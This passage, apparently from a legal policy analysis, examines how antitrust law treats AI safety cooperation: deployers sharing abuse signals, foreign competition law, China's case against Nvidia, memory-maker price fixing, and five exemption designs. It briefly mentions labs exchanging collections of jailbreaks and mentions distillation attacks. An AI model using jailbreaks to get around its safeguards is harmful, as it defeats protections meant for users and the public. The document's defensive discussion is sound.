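There is also little sign that the risk of triple damages keeps companies away from standards work. Congress counted tens of thousands of voluntary standards in 2004, when participants had no special protection. AI companies might be more cautious because a dispute over chips could involve billions of dollars, but they could ask the government to write the standard instead. Congress noted in the same findings that government standards are generally not open to antitrust challenge, and the companies' engineers could still advise on them.

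## Companies that deploy AI and the sharing of abuse signals

Chipmakers and cloud providers can count a customer's computing power, but they rarely learn what people do with a finished model, whereas deployers often do. For example, a customer of a coding assistant might ask for parts of a malicious program in ten separate sessions. The model's developer may receive those requests through the assistant's single account, mixed with those of 50,000 other users. The company that runs the assistant has the customer's login, payment card and network address, so it can see that all ten requests came from one person.

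Each deployer sees only its own customers, so someone banned by one company can open an account with another the same day. Deployers can therefore help each other most by sharing what they know about abuse.

### What deployers could share

Pooling information helps companies detect distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found had sent an average of about 670 prompts each, as many as a busy honest customer might send. If a lab spread the same campaign evenly over twenty deployers, each would have 1,200 of the accounts. The deployers might have to compare records to discover that the accounts used the same payment cards or network addresses.

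Deployers can also leak the conversations that labs use for distillation. Martindale (2026) writes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but labs that buy conversations from third parties are much harder to catch. A company that resells cheap access to Claude could record its customers' conversations and sell them to a lab that never opens an account with Anthropic.

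The signals that deployers could exchange differ in usefulness and in risk.

| Signal | What another deployer can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed prompts | Look for the same prompt in its own logs | A small change in wording defeats an exact match |
| Account indicators, such as payment details and network addresses | Find other accounts that the same people run | Honest customers may share an address with an abuser |
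| Incident reports | Check its own product for the same flaw | May reveal business plans |
| Names of banned users | Investigate or refuse the customer | Spreads the first company's mistakes |

### How hash-sharing works

A hash is a number that software computes from a file. Companies can compare hashes without sending each other the file. GIFCT, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, uses two kinds. A cryptographic hash identifies exact copies, because changing even one pixel produces a completely different number. Perceptual hashes are similar for similar pictures. One common type, PDQ, describes an image with 256 bits, and platforms often treat two images as a match if their hashes differ by at most 31 bits. The hash of a slightly compressed copy might differ from the original's by 12 bits, while the hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ by about 128.

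Prompts are harder to match than pictures. Adding a period to a prompt changes its cryptographic hash entirely, so a lab could avoid detection by varying its wording. Hashing also does little to hide a short prompt, since anyone who guesses the text can hash the guess and compare. The method works best for long templates that a lab reuses thousands of times, if deployers remove the parts that vary before hashing.

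### The bodies that share signals now

The oldest large databases contain images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British nonprofit, added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. A person views and grades each one, and a separate team checks the grades, according to the foundation's *All-time hash data*. A company that finds a match can therefore be fairly confident the material is illegal.

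Terrorist material requires more judgment, since a news program may show the same clip as a recruiter. Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding Hash List Sizes* cites this as one reason terrorism databases are comparatively small. GIFCT's database had about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, including roughly 123,500 that members added that year. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) counts 39 members, up from four in 2017. Anthropic joined in 2025, and X, a founding member as Twitter, left.

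Context matters even more for judging prompts than for judging video clips. A criminal and a hospital's security consultant may send the same request to find a security flaw in software, but only the consultant has the hospital's permission.

The closest model for AI deployers is Lantern, a program against child sexual exploitation that shares information about accounts as well as files. Its operator, the Tech Coalition, has 60 member companies, according to the Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report*. By the end of 2025, 28 technology companies and three financial institutions had enrolled in Lantern. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* breaks down the 983,602 signals that they shared that year:

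- 574,702 web addresses
- 369,230 hashes
- 32,729 keywords and prompts for generative AI
- 6,941 pieces of account information

Members reported acting against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content as a result. The true totals may be higher because reporting is voluntary. Account information was the smallest category, but it can expose a whole network. In one case, the payments company Block used signals from Meta to find 18 Cash App accounts that it connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material.

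Lantern has only begun to deal with AI. Members shared 5,641 signals related to AI-generated abuse in 2025, up from 327 the year before, and all of them came from social media companies. The most common were links to services that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The Tech Coalition plans to bring in more companies that offer AI products.

AI developers have a separate channel through the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and recipients may use it only for safety and security. The Forum's *Progress Update* says members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, so small deployers may wait a long time to be included.

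A channel can also fail because its members are afraid to use it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that companies will share less if taking part could oblige them to report incidents to regulators. A deployer that noticed a minor flaw might then keep quiet about it.

### Sharing a signal without agreeing on a response

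These programs let each company decide how to respond. GIFCT's *What is the hash-sharing database?* (2022) says that each participant decides how to use the database. Lantern requires a person to review material before uploading it, and each recipient must investigate for itself before acting, so bans are not automatic.

As with cloud providers, companies that deploy AI face much less antitrust risk from exchanging warnings than from promising each other to ban everyone on a list, which could be a group boycott.

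The Frontier Model Forum's members have stopped near this line in their work on distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. But Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, testified in June that members had not discussed how to counter it and had been cautious even about discussing how to identify it, according to Just Security.

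The two accounts are compatible if the Forum's members exchange evidence of attacks but avoid discussing how to respond. A joint response, such as an agreed limit on early access to new models, could restrict sales. But each company can block a suspicious account by itself, so some countermeasures don't require discussion in the Forum.

Meserole's testimony is good evidence that lawyers' caution has stopped conversations, but not that the law forbids them. In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asks only for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and says guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

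Developers also have a commercial reason to stop distillation, since a cheap copy takes their customers. In April testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) recommended measures, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor for misuse, that also help against other threats. Deployers fit that approach well because their account data can expose fraudsters and malware authors as well as distillers.

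### Lawsuits over joint standards for content and advertising

Joint efforts against harmful content have provoked antitrust claims even when the participants described them as voluntary. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an initiative of the World Federation of Advertisers, set common standards for the kinds of content advertisers might want to avoid. In August 2024, X sued the federation and several large advertisers, alleging they had used the alliance to organize a boycott of its platform. Two days later, the alliance said it would halt its work because it could not afford to fight the suit, according to Webster (2024), in *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*.

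In March 2026, Judge Jane Boyle of the federal court in Dallas dismissed X's claims with prejudice, so X can't refile them. She ruled that X had not shown any harm under the antitrust laws, as Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026) reported. A private plaintiff must prove antitrust injury, the kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent, and losing money is not enough. Boyle wrote that X's only alleged harm was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X", in a passage quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), a law firm that represented one of the advertisers.

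X has appealed to the Fifth Circuit. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, criticizes Boyle for finding antitrust injury only where the plaintiff's own competitors take part in the boycott. Yun argues that buyers who jointly bargain with a supplier injure that supplier directly, and cites *Professional Engineers* and *Indiana Dentists*. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* describes a brief that supports neither side but asks the court to keep the question of injury separate from whether the defendants broke the law. Yun has a point, since the insurers in *Indiana Dentists* were the dentists' customers, not their competitors. However, the FTC brought that case and did not have to prove a private injury.

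The video platform Rumble lost a similar suit, partly because it sued in the wrong court. JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit* reports that the dismissal was without prejudice, so Rumble may sue again.

Federal officials have been more receptive to such claims. The Trusted News Initiative, which the BBC leads, lets news organizations and technology platforms warn each other about dangerous false stories. Children's Health Defense, a group critical of vaccines, and several online publishers sued some of the news organizations, alleging that these organizations had used the initiative to get the platforms to suppress competing reports. In July 2025 the Justice Department filed a statement arguing that antitrust law protects competition in viewpoints as well as price. The statement is only a legal argument, but it concerned a warning system much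 like one that AI deployers might build. The plaintiffs also say they compete with the news organizations, so their claim of antitrust injury is stronger than X's.

In 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising company Omnicom to buy its competitor Interpublic (IPG) on the condition that Omnicom not agree with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Individual advertisers can still choose where their advertisements appear. The companies accepted the condition to complete their merger, so no court decided whether such an agreement would have been illegal.

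For AI deployers, the safest abuse list would cover only technical abuse such as malware, fraud and distillation, not misinformation or political extremism. Deployers would also need money for a legal defense. The advertisers' alliance closed nineteen months before its codefendants won, and a small nonprofit hosting an abuse list could close just as quickly.

### A legitimate start-up on the abuse list

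Suppose twenty deployers share a list of abusive accounts. A ten-person start-up tests hospitals' computer systems for security holes, with the hospitals' permission, and relies on products from twelve of the twenty. One deployer mistakes the start-up's prompts for preparations for a break-in, bans its account and adds it to the list. Nine other deployers ban the start-up within a week. The start-up can't finish its work and loses $2 million in profit.

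Such mistakes could be common, because abusers are rare. Suppose the deployers have a million business accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. Software that catches 90 percent of the abusers finds 900. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the honest customers, it adds 999 honest accounts to the list, and more than half of the list is wrong. If human reviewers then cleared 95 percent of those honest accounts and no abusers, about 50 errors would remain, or 5 percent of the list.

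The bans can also make the original mistake look better supported. If the other nine deployers add their own bans to the list, a twentieth company may think ten companies caught the start-up misbehaving, when only one investigated it. Each entry should therefore state which company saw the conduct and which only acted on the warning.

Correcting the entry would be difficult because Lantern's rules let only the company that uploaded a signal remove it. This keeps members from deleting each other's evidence, but the start-up would have to find out which company uploaded the entry. Removing the entry would not reverse the other nine bans. Lantern's members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 pieces of account information, but these figures include routine deletions under its data retention policy, so they are not an error rate.

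GIFCT requires each member to accept appeals from users, but the start-up would still have to file ten separate appeals. Whoever runs an AI abuse list could instead notify listed business customers, unless a warning would help a criminal escape. They could also send every correction to all the companies that received the entry, and drop entries after 90 days unless somebody renews them with fresh evidence.

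The start-up would have a weak antitrust case if each deployer had looked at its prompts and made its own decision, because ten similar decisions don't prove an agreement. If the list's rules required every member to ban listed accounts, the start-up could easily prove an agreement, but it might still struggle to show much harm to competition, because thousands of other deployers could serve it. Harm would be easier to show if the list also went to the few developers whose models nearly all of those deployers use, because a developer's ban could shut the start-up out of many products whose deployers had never received the list.

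The case would also change if two of the twenty deployers sold security testing. The start-up could then show that competitors had joined the boycott, which would help it establish antitrust injury even under Boyle's reasoning as Yun describes it. If it won, it could collect triple damages, or $6 million, from any one member of the boycott.

The start-up might do better under other laws. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a security company labeled a competitor's programs as potential threats and blocked them. The Ninth Circuit held that the federal law protecting companies that filter harmful online material does not cover blocking meant to hurt a competitor. The start-up could also sue for defamation or breach of contract, which the Schiff-Banks bill would not prevent.

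### Whether deployers need the same protection as developers

The argument for covering deployers is strongest for the exchange of warnings. Deployers hold evidence that developers lack, and they are often too small to have an antitrust lawyer on staff. *Just Security* similarly argues that legal review can be a greater barrier for start-ups than for large laboratories. If an exemption protected only developers, Anthropic could safely warn OpenAI about a distillation campaign, but a company that built its product on Claude would not know whether it could take part in the exchange.

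However, GIFCT has grown to 39 companies and Lantern to 31 without antitrust exemptions of their own. Much of the abuse deployers see, such as payment fraud and fake nudes, also falls outside the six risks in the Schiff-Banks bill, so the bill's sharing clause would not protect warnings about it. The bill also would not reliably have spared an organization like the advertisers' alliance its legal costs, because courts would rarely rule on the bill's defense early in a case.

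Agency guidance might be enough for a permanent list. Some of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts suggested that the agencies promptly answer requests for business review letters and advisory opinions. *Just Security* objects that the answers often take months, which is too slow for an urgent threat. But deployers could submit the list's rules for review before launching it, and would not need a new letter for each warning. The letter would not stop private suits.

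The argument is much weaker for the bill's delay clause, which covers agreements to limit the "use" of AI. Twenty deployers could cite it if they agreed to stop building on the models of a developer that had not signed a safety agreement. They would be jointly withholding business from a supplier, as X accused the advertisers of doing, and some of them might sell competing models. Deployers don't need protection for joint refusals to warn each other about abuse. Congress could protect them as it would developers when they share signals, on the condition that they correct false ones, and leave joint refusals under ordinary antitrust law.

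## Chip firms outside the United States and foreign competition law

The Schiff-Banks bill appears to cover both ASML and TSMC, but Congress can protect them only from suits under American antitrust law. It can't protect ASML from the European Commission or TSMC from Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission. This limit matters because much of the chip supply chain is run from other countries.

The Netherlands has the only seller of extreme ultraviolet machines, Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and two of the three large memory makers are South Korean. In Japan, Tokyo Electron sells nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals for extreme ultraviolet printing, and Japanese companies make most of those chemicals. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes nearly all the insulating film inside the packages of high-end processors. An agreement to limit chips at the factory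 would therefore need the cooperation of companies that answer first to governments other than the US government.

### How one agreement reaches several authorities

Under the effects principle, a country may apply its competition law to an agreement made abroad that harms competition in its market. American courts developed the idea. In 1945 a federal appeals court applied the Sherman Act to foreign aluminum makers that had agreed on production quotas through a Swiss company, because they had intended the quotas to affect imports into the United States. The European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China now also apply their competition laws to foreign cartels.

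If Nvidia, AMD and TSMC agreed to supply only members of a safety pact, a developer in Paris that was refused chips could complain to the European Commission or sue in a French court, even if an American exemption blocked its suit in California. A developer in Seoul that was refused chips under the same agreement could complain to South Korea's Fair Trade Commission.

EU competition law would probably cover a worldwide refusal to supply chips, even if the chipmakers argued that they had done nothing in Europe because they sold nothing there. Intel made a similar argument about its payments to Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, to delay or cancel laptops with AMD processors. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that EU law applies to conduct abroad if it will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the Union. Few of the laptops would have reached Europe, but the Court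 looked at Intel's whole strategy against AMD.

### The wood pulp exporters

In the leading European case on an American antitrust exemption, the European Commission decided in 1984 that about 40 wood pulp producers had coordinated their prices. Most were in Finland, Sweden, Canada and the United States, none of which then belonged to the European Community. Several American producers sold through an export association, a type of group that the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 exempts from American antitrust law. They argued that Europe should not punish conduct that American policy allowed.

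The Court of Justice rejected this argument in its *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1988. It held that the deciding factor was where the producers had carried out their agreement, which they had done in Europe by selling to customers there at the agreed prices. It also saw no conflict between American and European law, because the Webb-Pomerene Act allowed export cartels but did not require them, so the American companies could have obeyed both laws by competing.

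In 1993 the Court annulled most of the Commission's findings against the producers, because their similar prices had other plausible explanations. But its earlier ruling on the American exemption still stands.

American courts reason similarly. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), London reinsurers argued that British law allowed their joint restrictions on insurance. The US Supreme Court rejected this defense because the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. The Schiff-Banks bill would also permit cooperation without requiring it, so it would give Nvidia or ASML little defense in Europe.

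A legal order to coordinate could protect companies better than an exemption. American buyers of vitamin C won a jury verdict of roughly $147 million, after trebling, against Chinese exporters that had fixed prices. A federal appeals court threw out the verdict in 2021 because Chinese law had required the exporters to coordinate. European judges don't have to follow that decision, and *Wood Pulp* did not settle what would happen if American law had required the cartel. The closest European guidance is a 2003 case about Italian match makers, in which the Court of Justice held that a competition authority must set aside a national law that requires a cartel, but may not punish companies for having obeyed the law before that decision. It is unclear whether a company could rely on an American law in the same way.

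An American order also puts less direct pressure on ASML, a Dutch company, than on Nvidia. ASML would be safer with an order from the Dutch government, which since 2023 has required it to get licenses to export some of its machines. Those licenses are required under security law, and ASML can comply without making an agreement with a competitor.

### Seeking approval in Europe

Article 101(1) of the EU treaty expressly bans agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A compute limit could do all four. Article 101(3) excuses an agreement that meets four conditions:

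- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable to that benefit.
- The companies still face competition in a substantial part of the market.

Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exemption from EU competition law, and they must prove that it does if the European Commission disagrees. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue in the previous business year. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $177.8 billion for the first half of its fiscal year. At that pace, the maximum fine would be about $36 billion, though the Commission's fines are usually far below the limit.

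EU competition law leaves more room for safety arguments than *Professional Engineers* does. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors have a chapter on sustainability, which they define broadly enough to include human rights, resilient infrastructure and animal welfare. They don't mention AI safety, but the list is open-ended, so a lawyer could argue that it covers preventing a catastrophe, though nobody has tested that argument.

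Under the guidelines, a sustainability standard is unlikely to harm competition appreciably if it meets six conditions. All interested competitors can take part in writing it. It doesn't force outsiders to comply, and members remain free to go further than it requires. They exchange only the sensitive information that the standard needs, and outsiders can adopt it later on fair terms. Finally, either the standard causes no significant rise in price or loss of quality, or the members have no more than 20 percent of any affected market.

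ASML, TSMC and Nvidia all have market shares far above 20 percent, so their standard would qualify only if it did not significantly raise prices or lower quality. A common method for reporting a chip's location might meet that condition. A compute limit probably would not, since it makes models less capable or delays them. A refusal to supply non-signatories fails more clearly, because it forces outsiders to comply.

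An agreement outside these conditions can still qualify under Article 101(3). The guidelines accept collective benefits, such as cleaner air, if the people who benefit substantially overlap with the customers who bear the cost. AI companies could show this overlap more easily than companies in most other industries, because a catastrophe could hurt nearly everyone, including their customers. They would have difficulty with evidence, because the guidelines require benefits that companies can describe and verify, and nobody can say with confidence how much a given compute limit lowers the chance of a disaster.

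The guidelines also allow agreements that only implement a precise requirement of a binding international treaty. A treaty with a numerical compute limit would therefore help suppliers in Europe much more than an American exemption would, but no such treaty exists.

Companies can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question. In July 2025 it issued two guidance letters, one about port operators jointly buying electric equipment and the other about carmakers negotiating patent licenses as a group. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it also sent drug makers a letter that allowed them to coordinate production of scarce hospital medicines. The pandemic letter is the more useful precedent for an emergency, though the drug makers were trying to increase output. A guidance letter does not bind national courts, so the Paris developer could still sue.

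### Approval in Asia

| Place | How companies can seek approval | How well an AI safety agreement fits |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Apply to the Fair Trade Commission, which can approve a joint act for up to five years | Good for common specifications and joint research |
| South Korea | Apply to the Fair Trade Commission for one of several listed purposes, including research | Fair for joint testing, poor for an output limit |
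| Japan | Consult the Fair Trade Commission before starting | Useful for standards, but no exemption |
| China | Prove during an investigation that the agreement serves a listed purpose, including the public interest | Uncertain, with no formal approval in advance |

Taiwan has the clearest procedure. To be approved under its law, a joint act must benefit the economy as a whole and the public interest, and acceptable purposes include innovation and limiting output during a slump. The rule on joint acts covers only competitors at the same level of the supply chain, so TSMC would not need this approval for an ordinary contract with Nvidia, although other parts of the law could apply.

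Japan's Fair Trade Commission has shown some willingness to consider social goals. In 2023 it issued guidelines on how companies may cooperate to reduce environmental harm. AI companies could argue by analogy that cooperation on safety should also be allowed, but the guidelines do not assure them that the commission would agree.

An agreement among suppliers from all these places would have to satisfy each authority separately. If Taiwan approved a compute limit for three years and South Korea refused, Samsung and SK Hynix could not rely on Taiwan's approval at home. If the companies revised the limit every few months as training methods improved, they might have to return to the authorities each time.

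Foreign authorities have said very little about AI safety cooperation. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's antitrust chief argued in September 2026 that competition lowers the risks of AI. A senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about AI safety collaborations before judging them. The EU chief's remark is a bad sign for a pause, which deliberately reduces competition, but it does not settle how the EU would treat joint testing. The authorities in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China do not appear to have taken a public position.

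Some foreign competition regulators are already examining conduct that a safety agreement would change. In its August filing, Nvidia disclosed broad requests for information from regulators in the EU, Britain, China and South Korea, as well as the United States. The requests cover its investments in companies that develop models and how it allocates its supply. If Nvidia began to favor developers that had signed a safety pact, it would have to explain that to all of these regulators.

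### China's case against Nvidia

China's competition regulator has accused Nvidia of breaking a promise to supply Chinese customers fairly. Nvidia made the promise to win approval for its $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment lets thousands of processors work together.

Nvidia announced the purchase in March 2019 and applied for Chinese approval that April. The United States, the EU and Mexico had approved the deal by the time China finished its review a year later, according to Caixin Global (2020). The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for graphics processors above 95 percent and worried that the merger would hurt competition.

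SAMR approved the deal in April 2020 on seven conditions, two of them confidential. The other five cover bundling, supply, interoperability, open-source software and the protection of information, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026). Ni, in *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查*, explains that Nvidia may not force customers to buy its processors and Mellanox's equipment together, or give worse prices, service or software to customers who buy only one. Nvidia also had to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and equal terms.

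American export controls soon made that promise hard to keep. In August 2022 the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia offered weaker versions, and in October 2023 the government restricted those too. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license for another weakened chip, the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments.

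SAMR opened its investigation in December 2024. On September 15, 2025, it announced that Nvidia had violated China's anti-monopoly law and the Mellanox decision, and that it would investigate further, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025). PBS reported that the statement was one sentence long and mentioned no punishment.

According to Nvidia's filing, export controls had required the company to offer degraded products in China, and SAMR considered this unfair discrimination against Chinese customers. Nvidia has an interest in presenting itself as caught between two governments, and SAMR has not published final conclusions that would allow the account to be checked. If the account is accurate, Nvidia could not obey both governments. The wood pulp exporters did not face that conflict, because they could have competed without breaking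 any law.

In November 2025, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a trade deal announced that China would end its investigations of American chip companies, including the antitrust ones. Nvidia still described its case as unresolved in August 2026. SAMR had published no final conclusions as of December 3, according to *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia has had the right since April to ask SAMR to lift the conditions, but they bind the company until SAMR formally does so.

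In December, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees that Nvidia had agreed, as one of the conditions, to keep Mellanox's engineering operations and staff in Israel, according to ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026). He said Nvidia had already planned to do so. Teter also testified that the regulators feared Nvidia would "turn Mellanox technology into U.S. technology" and Chinese customers would lose access to it, according to the transcript quoted in Associated Press' *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026). If he is right, China was using merger review to protect itself against American export controls more than two years before those controls covered Nvidia's best AI chips.

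The conflict could get worse, because the leaders of two House committees want new export controls before the end of the year and Vice President JD Vance has encouraged Congress to strengthen the existing ones. They are pressing a company whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 11 and returned on November 23 at President Trump's request.

Beijing's conduct weakens its complaint about supply. Since February 2026, the US government has licensed small sales of the more powerful H200 to particular Chinese customers. Nvidia reports that the Chinese government restricted those sales, which came to less than 1 percent of the company's data-center revenue in the latest quarter. Together with the White House's promise, this suggests that the case is partly a bargaining tool in a trade dispute. The case is therefore a poor guide to how SAMR would treat an ordinary agreement between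 competitors, but it shows that obeying an American law may be no defense in China.

A private safety agreement would put Nvidia in an even weaker position. If it refused networking equipment to a Chinese developer because the developer had not signed a safety pact, it would be breaking its promise of fair supply by choice, since no export control would require the refusal. Nvidia warns investors that SAMR could fine it or restrict its networking business, and the Schiff-Banks bill could not protect it from either penalty.

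Safety features in chips can also reduce foreign sales before any law requires them. After members of Congress proposed mandatory features, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether Nvidia's H20 chip had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it did, but says the questions discouraged customers from buying the chip.

### Memory makers and limits on output

Memory makers are risky partners for any agreement that limits output, because several have been convicted of fixing prices. Between 1999 and 2002, makers of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, conspired to fix the prices they charged computer companies. Samsung pleaded guilty in the United States and paid $300 million, and Hynix, now SK Hynix, paid $185 million. Infineon of Germany and Elpida of Japan also pleaded guilty, which brought total fines to more than $730 million, and several executives went to prison.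 In 2010 the European Commission found that ten producers had taken part in overlapping conduct, and fined nine of them a total of €331 million. Micron, the tenth, avoided fines in both the United States and Europe by cooperating.

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the makers of high-bandwidth memory, now control roughly 90 percent of the world's DRAM supply, according to Hunt (2026), in *"DRAM oligopolists" are working together to inflate prices and choke supply*. Yu (2026) reported in *AI memory boom turns price hikes into antitrust flashpoint across supply chain* that demand for AI has driven record price increases that are squeezing manufacturers further down the supply chain.

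A class action filed in California in June 2026 accuses Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of fixing prices again. The plaintiffs allege that the companies coordinated their shift to high-bandwidth memory and used it as a pretext for cutting production of older DDR3 and DDR4 memory, according to *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron sued over alleged DRAM price fixing* (James, 2026). In November a judge denied Samsung's motion to dismiss, according to TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring to inflate RAM* (2026).

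That ruling does not establish that the companies colluded. AI memory is very profitable, so each company had its own reason to make more of it and less of everything else. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of an earlier suit over DRAM prices because the buyers had not plausibly ruled out that the companies acted independently. But the new suit shows that an explanation based on AI can easily look like a pretext when output falls and prices rise.

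A safety limit would create the same suspicion. If the three companies agreed to make 10 percent less high-bandwidth memory and the price rose by 20 percent, their revenue would rise by 8 percent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08) while their costs fell. They would earn more whether or not the limit made AI safer. Unlike a cloud provider that gives up a sale, they would have no lost revenue to offer as evidence of good faith in an American court under the Schiff-Banks bill. They would still have to defend the agreement in Brussels and Seoul.

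Memory makers can contribute safely by separately reporting their shipments to a government agency, which could compare them with the number of AI processors that chip designers say they have sold. An unexplained gap might reveal undeclared processors. The memory makers would not need to discuss output with each other, and if the agency kept each company's figures confidential, the reports would do little to help them raise prices.

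## Five ways to define who is protected, tested on the same cases

An American statute can't protect Samsung in Seoul or ASML in Brussels, but Congress can still decide which companies it protects at home, and for what. It has at least five options:

- A developer-only exemption lets frontier developers share safety information and agree to slow down. Suppliers and deployers get no protection.
- An act-based exemption, such as the Schiff-Banks bill, protects any company, but only for the acts it lists.
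- A split exemption protects developers and deployers for most joint safety work, though not for boycotts. It protects suppliers only for a short list of acts, such as reporting how much compute a customer uses, and only if they apply the same safety conditions to every customer.
- A supervised exemption treats developers and deployers as a split exemption does. It protects suppliers only when they carry out a government order, or an agreement that officials have approved and monitor.
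- Under guidance alone, Congress passes nothing. The Justice Department and the FTC publish guidelines and tell companies by letter whether they would challenge a particular plan.

Five cases bring out the differences:

- **The refused lab:** three cloud providers and a leading chipmaker agree to supply no more than 5,000 chips to any developer outside a safety pact, and turn down a non-signatory's order for 32,000.
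- **The relayed terms:** a chipmaker puts the same limit on training in its contracts with four developers, and tells one of them that the other three will sign.
- **The audited customer:** a chipmaker with 80 percent of the market sells only to developers that pass its own safety audit.
- **The split order:** a developer divides a training run of 10²⁶ operations among four clouds, so that none of them sees enough to investigate.
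- **The wrongly listed start-up:** twenty deployers share a list of abusers, and ten of them ban a security-testing company that one deployer listed by mistake.

| Option | What it protects | What stays exposed | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-only exemption | The four developers' agreement on a training limit, unless they lose protection by including the chipmaker | The chipmaker that relays the terms, clouds that only rent out chips, deployers that share warnings | The refused lab, if clouds that train models claim protection as developers |
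| Act-based exemption (Schiff-Banks) | The relayed terms, after notice to the Justice Department; warnings about listed dangers; possibly the joint refusal | The chipmaker's audit; most warnings about split orders | The refused lab and the start-up |
| Split exemption | Limits that each customer has accepted, neutral audits, exchanges of compute totals, abuse warnings | The joint refusal; audits that favor some customers | Small developers that struggle to meet equal conditions; the start-up, unless the law requires corrections |
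| Supervised exemption | Supplier measures that the government orders or approves; abuse warnings | Supplier measures without approval | Developers that the administration dislikes; the start-up, unless the law requires corrections |
| Guidance alone | Nothing from private or state suits, though a favorable letter makes a federal case unlikely | All five cases, to different degrees | The public, if lawyers block useful warnings |

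### The cases that separate the options

The refused lab matters most, because it could lose $500 million through an agreement it never joined. Guidance alone and a split exemption both leave its right to sue intact. Under a developer-only exemption, Amazon, Google and Microsoft might be immune because they train models. The lab could still sue the chipmaker for the whole loss, tripled to $1.5 billion, so a well-advised chipmaker would not join the refusal. Congress could also protect developers only for what they do as developers, which would leave their cloud businesses open to lawsuits.

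Under the Schiff-Banks bill, the lab's case depends on whether the delay clause permits boycotts. The bill's ban begins "Subsection (a)(1) shall not be construed to permit", so it covers only sharing. Congress could settle the question by deleting "(1)", which would extend the ban to delays.

That edit might go too far. The bill's supporters want developers to be able to release new models to trusted partners first, and a company left out could call that a boycott. An article in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, raises this concern about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large companies early access to a model that finds security flaws. A narrower ban would stop companies from jointly withholding chips or computing power from a developer because it has not joined an agreement.

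The relayed terms show the main weakness of a developer-only exemption, which is that it could leave the chipmaker liable for an agreement its customers were free to make. The Schiff-Banks bill also covers a chipmaker that can prove its purpose. A split exemption could reach a similar result by letting a supplier count, report and enforce a limit, but only for developers that have accepted it. Their consent would mean little if refusing meant losing their chips, so the law would also have to stop suppliers from punishing a refusal.

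The chipmaker that audits its customers acts alone, so the Schiff-Banks bill does not cover it. A split exemption could list neutral audits as protected conduct, but the chipmaker would lose that protection if it excused failed tests for a developer it partly owned. The duty to treat customers equally should cover safety conditions and delivery dates but not prices, because judges would otherwise have to decide what discount a buyer of 32,000 chips deserves. Equal conditions would still burden small developers more than large ones.

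In the split-order case, a split exemption could list the exchange of compute totals, so cloud providers would not have to connect the order with one of the six risks in the Schiff-Banks bill. A government requirement to report to a single agency would still work better.

The start-up fares about the same under every statute that covers deployers. Its antitrust claim was already weak, and it mainly needs a quick correction, which the Schiff-Banks bill does not require.

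### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

Congress already has a model for a supervised exemption. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president steer industry for national defense, and its section 708 allows competitors to cooperate under official supervision. The process has four main steps:

1. The president finds that there may be a "direct threat to the national defense" or to the programs that prepare for it, as the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs* requires.
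2. Companies draft a voluntary agreement at meetings that an official chairs. The government announces the meetings in the Federal Register and keeps a full transcript.
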